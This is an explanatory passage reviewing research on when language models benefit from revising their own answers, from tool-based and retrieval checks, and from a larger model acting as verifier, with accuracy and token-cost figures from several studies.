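Reflecting selectively can give more accurate answers than always or never reflecting, but sometimes only slightly. In one successful case from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.45% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ without reflection, 84.13% when it always revised, and 85.08% when a rule chose which revisions to accept. For a Qwen model on questions about cause and correlation, always revising raised accuracy from 71.24% to 79.52%, and selecting revisions added only 0.18 points more.

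### Tools, retrieval and separate verifiers

If a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code, that check is usually more reliable than the model's own judgment. But the quality of the check matters. *BiVerify* (2026) compared three ways of checking mathematics solutions, starting from the same 543 right and 647 wrong answers. Two methods based on programs fixed 61 and 79 of the wrong answers, while a third that combines forward and backward checks fixed 261. Each method also made between 20 and 23 of the right answers wrong.

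When a model may never have learned a fact, retrieval is more useful than asking the same model to reflect. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates the chance of flagging a wrong claim from the chance of correcting it. If the system flags an error in an obscure fact without supplying the correct value, the chance of a successful correction is close to zero, so better error detection barely improves accuracy.

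A stronger model can also act as a separate verifier. Agrawal and colleagues gave small models' conflicting answers to gpt-oss-120b, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI, and asked it to choose one:

| Accuracy | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Entrance exams (JEEBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among four answers | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checks its own answers | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
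| Larger model judges the answers | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |

The larger model was called only when the samples disagreed, which limited the increase in tokens to between 21% and 69%. Letting it reason freely before choosing worked better than using a detailed checklist. Half of the questions were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped select, but the gains also held on the original questions.

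Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well the larger model answers the questions on its own. If it did better alone, there would be little reason to use the small models.

Checking an answer can also take more compute than generating it. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a system that checks each step of a mathematical argument generated an average of 44,761 tokens per problem, about as many as generating eight or nine new solutions would take. Counting the text it read as well, the total was equivalent to 19 solutions. Of the answers the system accepted, 87.6% were right, compared with 82.9% of those accepted by a vote among eight solutions. The vote accepted only 35 answers, so the difference could be due to chance.
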